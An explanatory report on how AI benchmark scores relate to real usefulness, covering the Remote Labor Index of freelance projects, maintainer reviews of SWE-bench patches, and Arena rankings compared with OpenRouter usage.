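Benchmarks can agree with each other and still be poor guides to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI systems directly on such work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, on which professionals had spent over 6,000 hours and earned more than $140,000 in total. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and vote on whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that a client would. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

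Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* reports that the best system had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Time | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best system at launch | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
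| | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| | Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Other benchmarks would have suggested a very different level of performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI. Yet the same model produced acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. A freelancer has to interpret a client's brief, operate design software and notice when a drawing looks wrong. A mathematics test measures none of these skills, so the gap doesn't mean that the mathematics score is inflated.

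Published scores predicted the order of the systems better. Artificial Analysis had scored Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra one point apart on its general index, and they also did about equally well on the freelance projects. Early rankings on the Remote Labor Index were much less reliable, because a 2.5% success rate on 240 projects is only six successes, and one more could have changed which system led.

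Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better testing conditions, so it overstates how much the models themselves improved. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the systems stronger software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticized drafts. It allowed $50 of computing per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. Developers now report the index in launch announcements, which gives them a reason to train their models on similar projects.

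The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. To notice that the 3D model is crude, a judge has to open and inspect the file, which current AI systems don't do reliably.

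METR's time horizon was a poor guide to performance on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If it applied, systems would fail more often on projects that take people longer, but their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, remain hard for AI, while it finishes some long coding jobs in minutes. A benchmark can therefore predict time horizon well and still be of little use for predicting which freelance jobs a system can do.

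Even a high automation rate would not prove that a system could replace a freelancer. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants.

### Patches that maintainers would accept

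Coding benchmarks resemble the work they stand for more closely, so their scores can be compared more directly with performance on that work. SWE-bench scores a patch only by running the project's tests, but the maintainers who decide whether to merge it into the main code also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted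 rate would be 50%.

The adjusted rates averaged 24 points below the SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the original problem.

Tuning may not have caused any of this gap, because a system can honestly pass the tests with code that a maintainer would reject. METR also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller for current systems.

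The maintainers' judgments also show that a real difference in scores can exaggerate a difference in usefulness. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers would have merged barely more of Opus 4's patches, because many of its extra passes had poor code quality. GPT-5 did about as well as Anthropic's best models on the tests but wrote noticeably worse code, so a company choosing between them by SWE-bench scores alone would have missed that difference.

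It is less clear whether the gap between scores and maintainers' standards is growing. METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that held the record at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1.

Acceptance rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 patches that AI agents had submitted to real projects. Projects merged 83% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex, 59% from Claude Code and 43% from GitHub's Copilot. Codex's rate is higher than the 68% of human patches that METR's maintainers accepted, which suggests that many of these projects had lower standards or easier tasks. Projects tend to accept documentation changes more readily than complicated repairs, for instance. People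 also choose which agent to use for which task, so the agent with the highest rate is not necessarily the best.

A benchmark can include more of what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Patches must pass hidden tests and meet the maintainers' written standards for style and scope. Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells the coding agent Devin. An AI developer can also train a system to satisfy written standards, but some of that training would produce code that maintainers prefer, so it would be less wasteful than memorizing repairs.

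### Leaderboard rank and actual use

Customers choose models for far more kinds of work than a panel of evaluators can test. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, compared Arena ratings with usage on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. They matched 213 of OpenRouter's 408 models to models on the Arena, and these 213 accounted for 71% of the text that OpenRouter's customers processed. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader accounted for 70% of usage.

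So people mostly avoid models that rank far down, but 150 points is a wide band. The leader wins only about 70% of its comparisons with a model 150 points below it. When Hays and colleagues studied the Arena, the top 20 models were within about 56 points of each other, so the band probably included many more than 20. The finding supports using the Arena to shortlist models, but it is no reason to prefer the first model to the tenth.

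Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models also shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Over a similar period, customers spread their usage over more models and developers. Raman and colleagues also found that some developers keep the same relative strengths from quarter to quarter. Cohere's models, for example, consistently did better in creative writing than they did overall. A customer who wants a writing assistant may therefore learn more from the creative writing ratings than from the overall ranking.

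Usage is an imperfect check on rankings because customers can see the rankings too. Suppose half of all customers choose the top-ranked model without trying any other. That model will have at least half the market even if it is the worst of the leading systems, and the ranking will seem to have predicted what people wanted. Price, speed and familiarity also affect usage. Some of OpenRouter's traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically, so that traffic doesn't reflect customers' judgments of quality.

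Usage some months after a launch is better evidence than usage at launch, because disappointed customers have had time to leave. But frontier models lose customers to newer rivals so quickly that a fall in usage may reflect better competition rather than disappointment. In blind comparisons, people don't know which model wrote a reply, so its rank can't influence them. Caoui's randomized comparisons are therefore better evidence than market share that scores track something people value, though people can judge a single reply more easily than a month of work.
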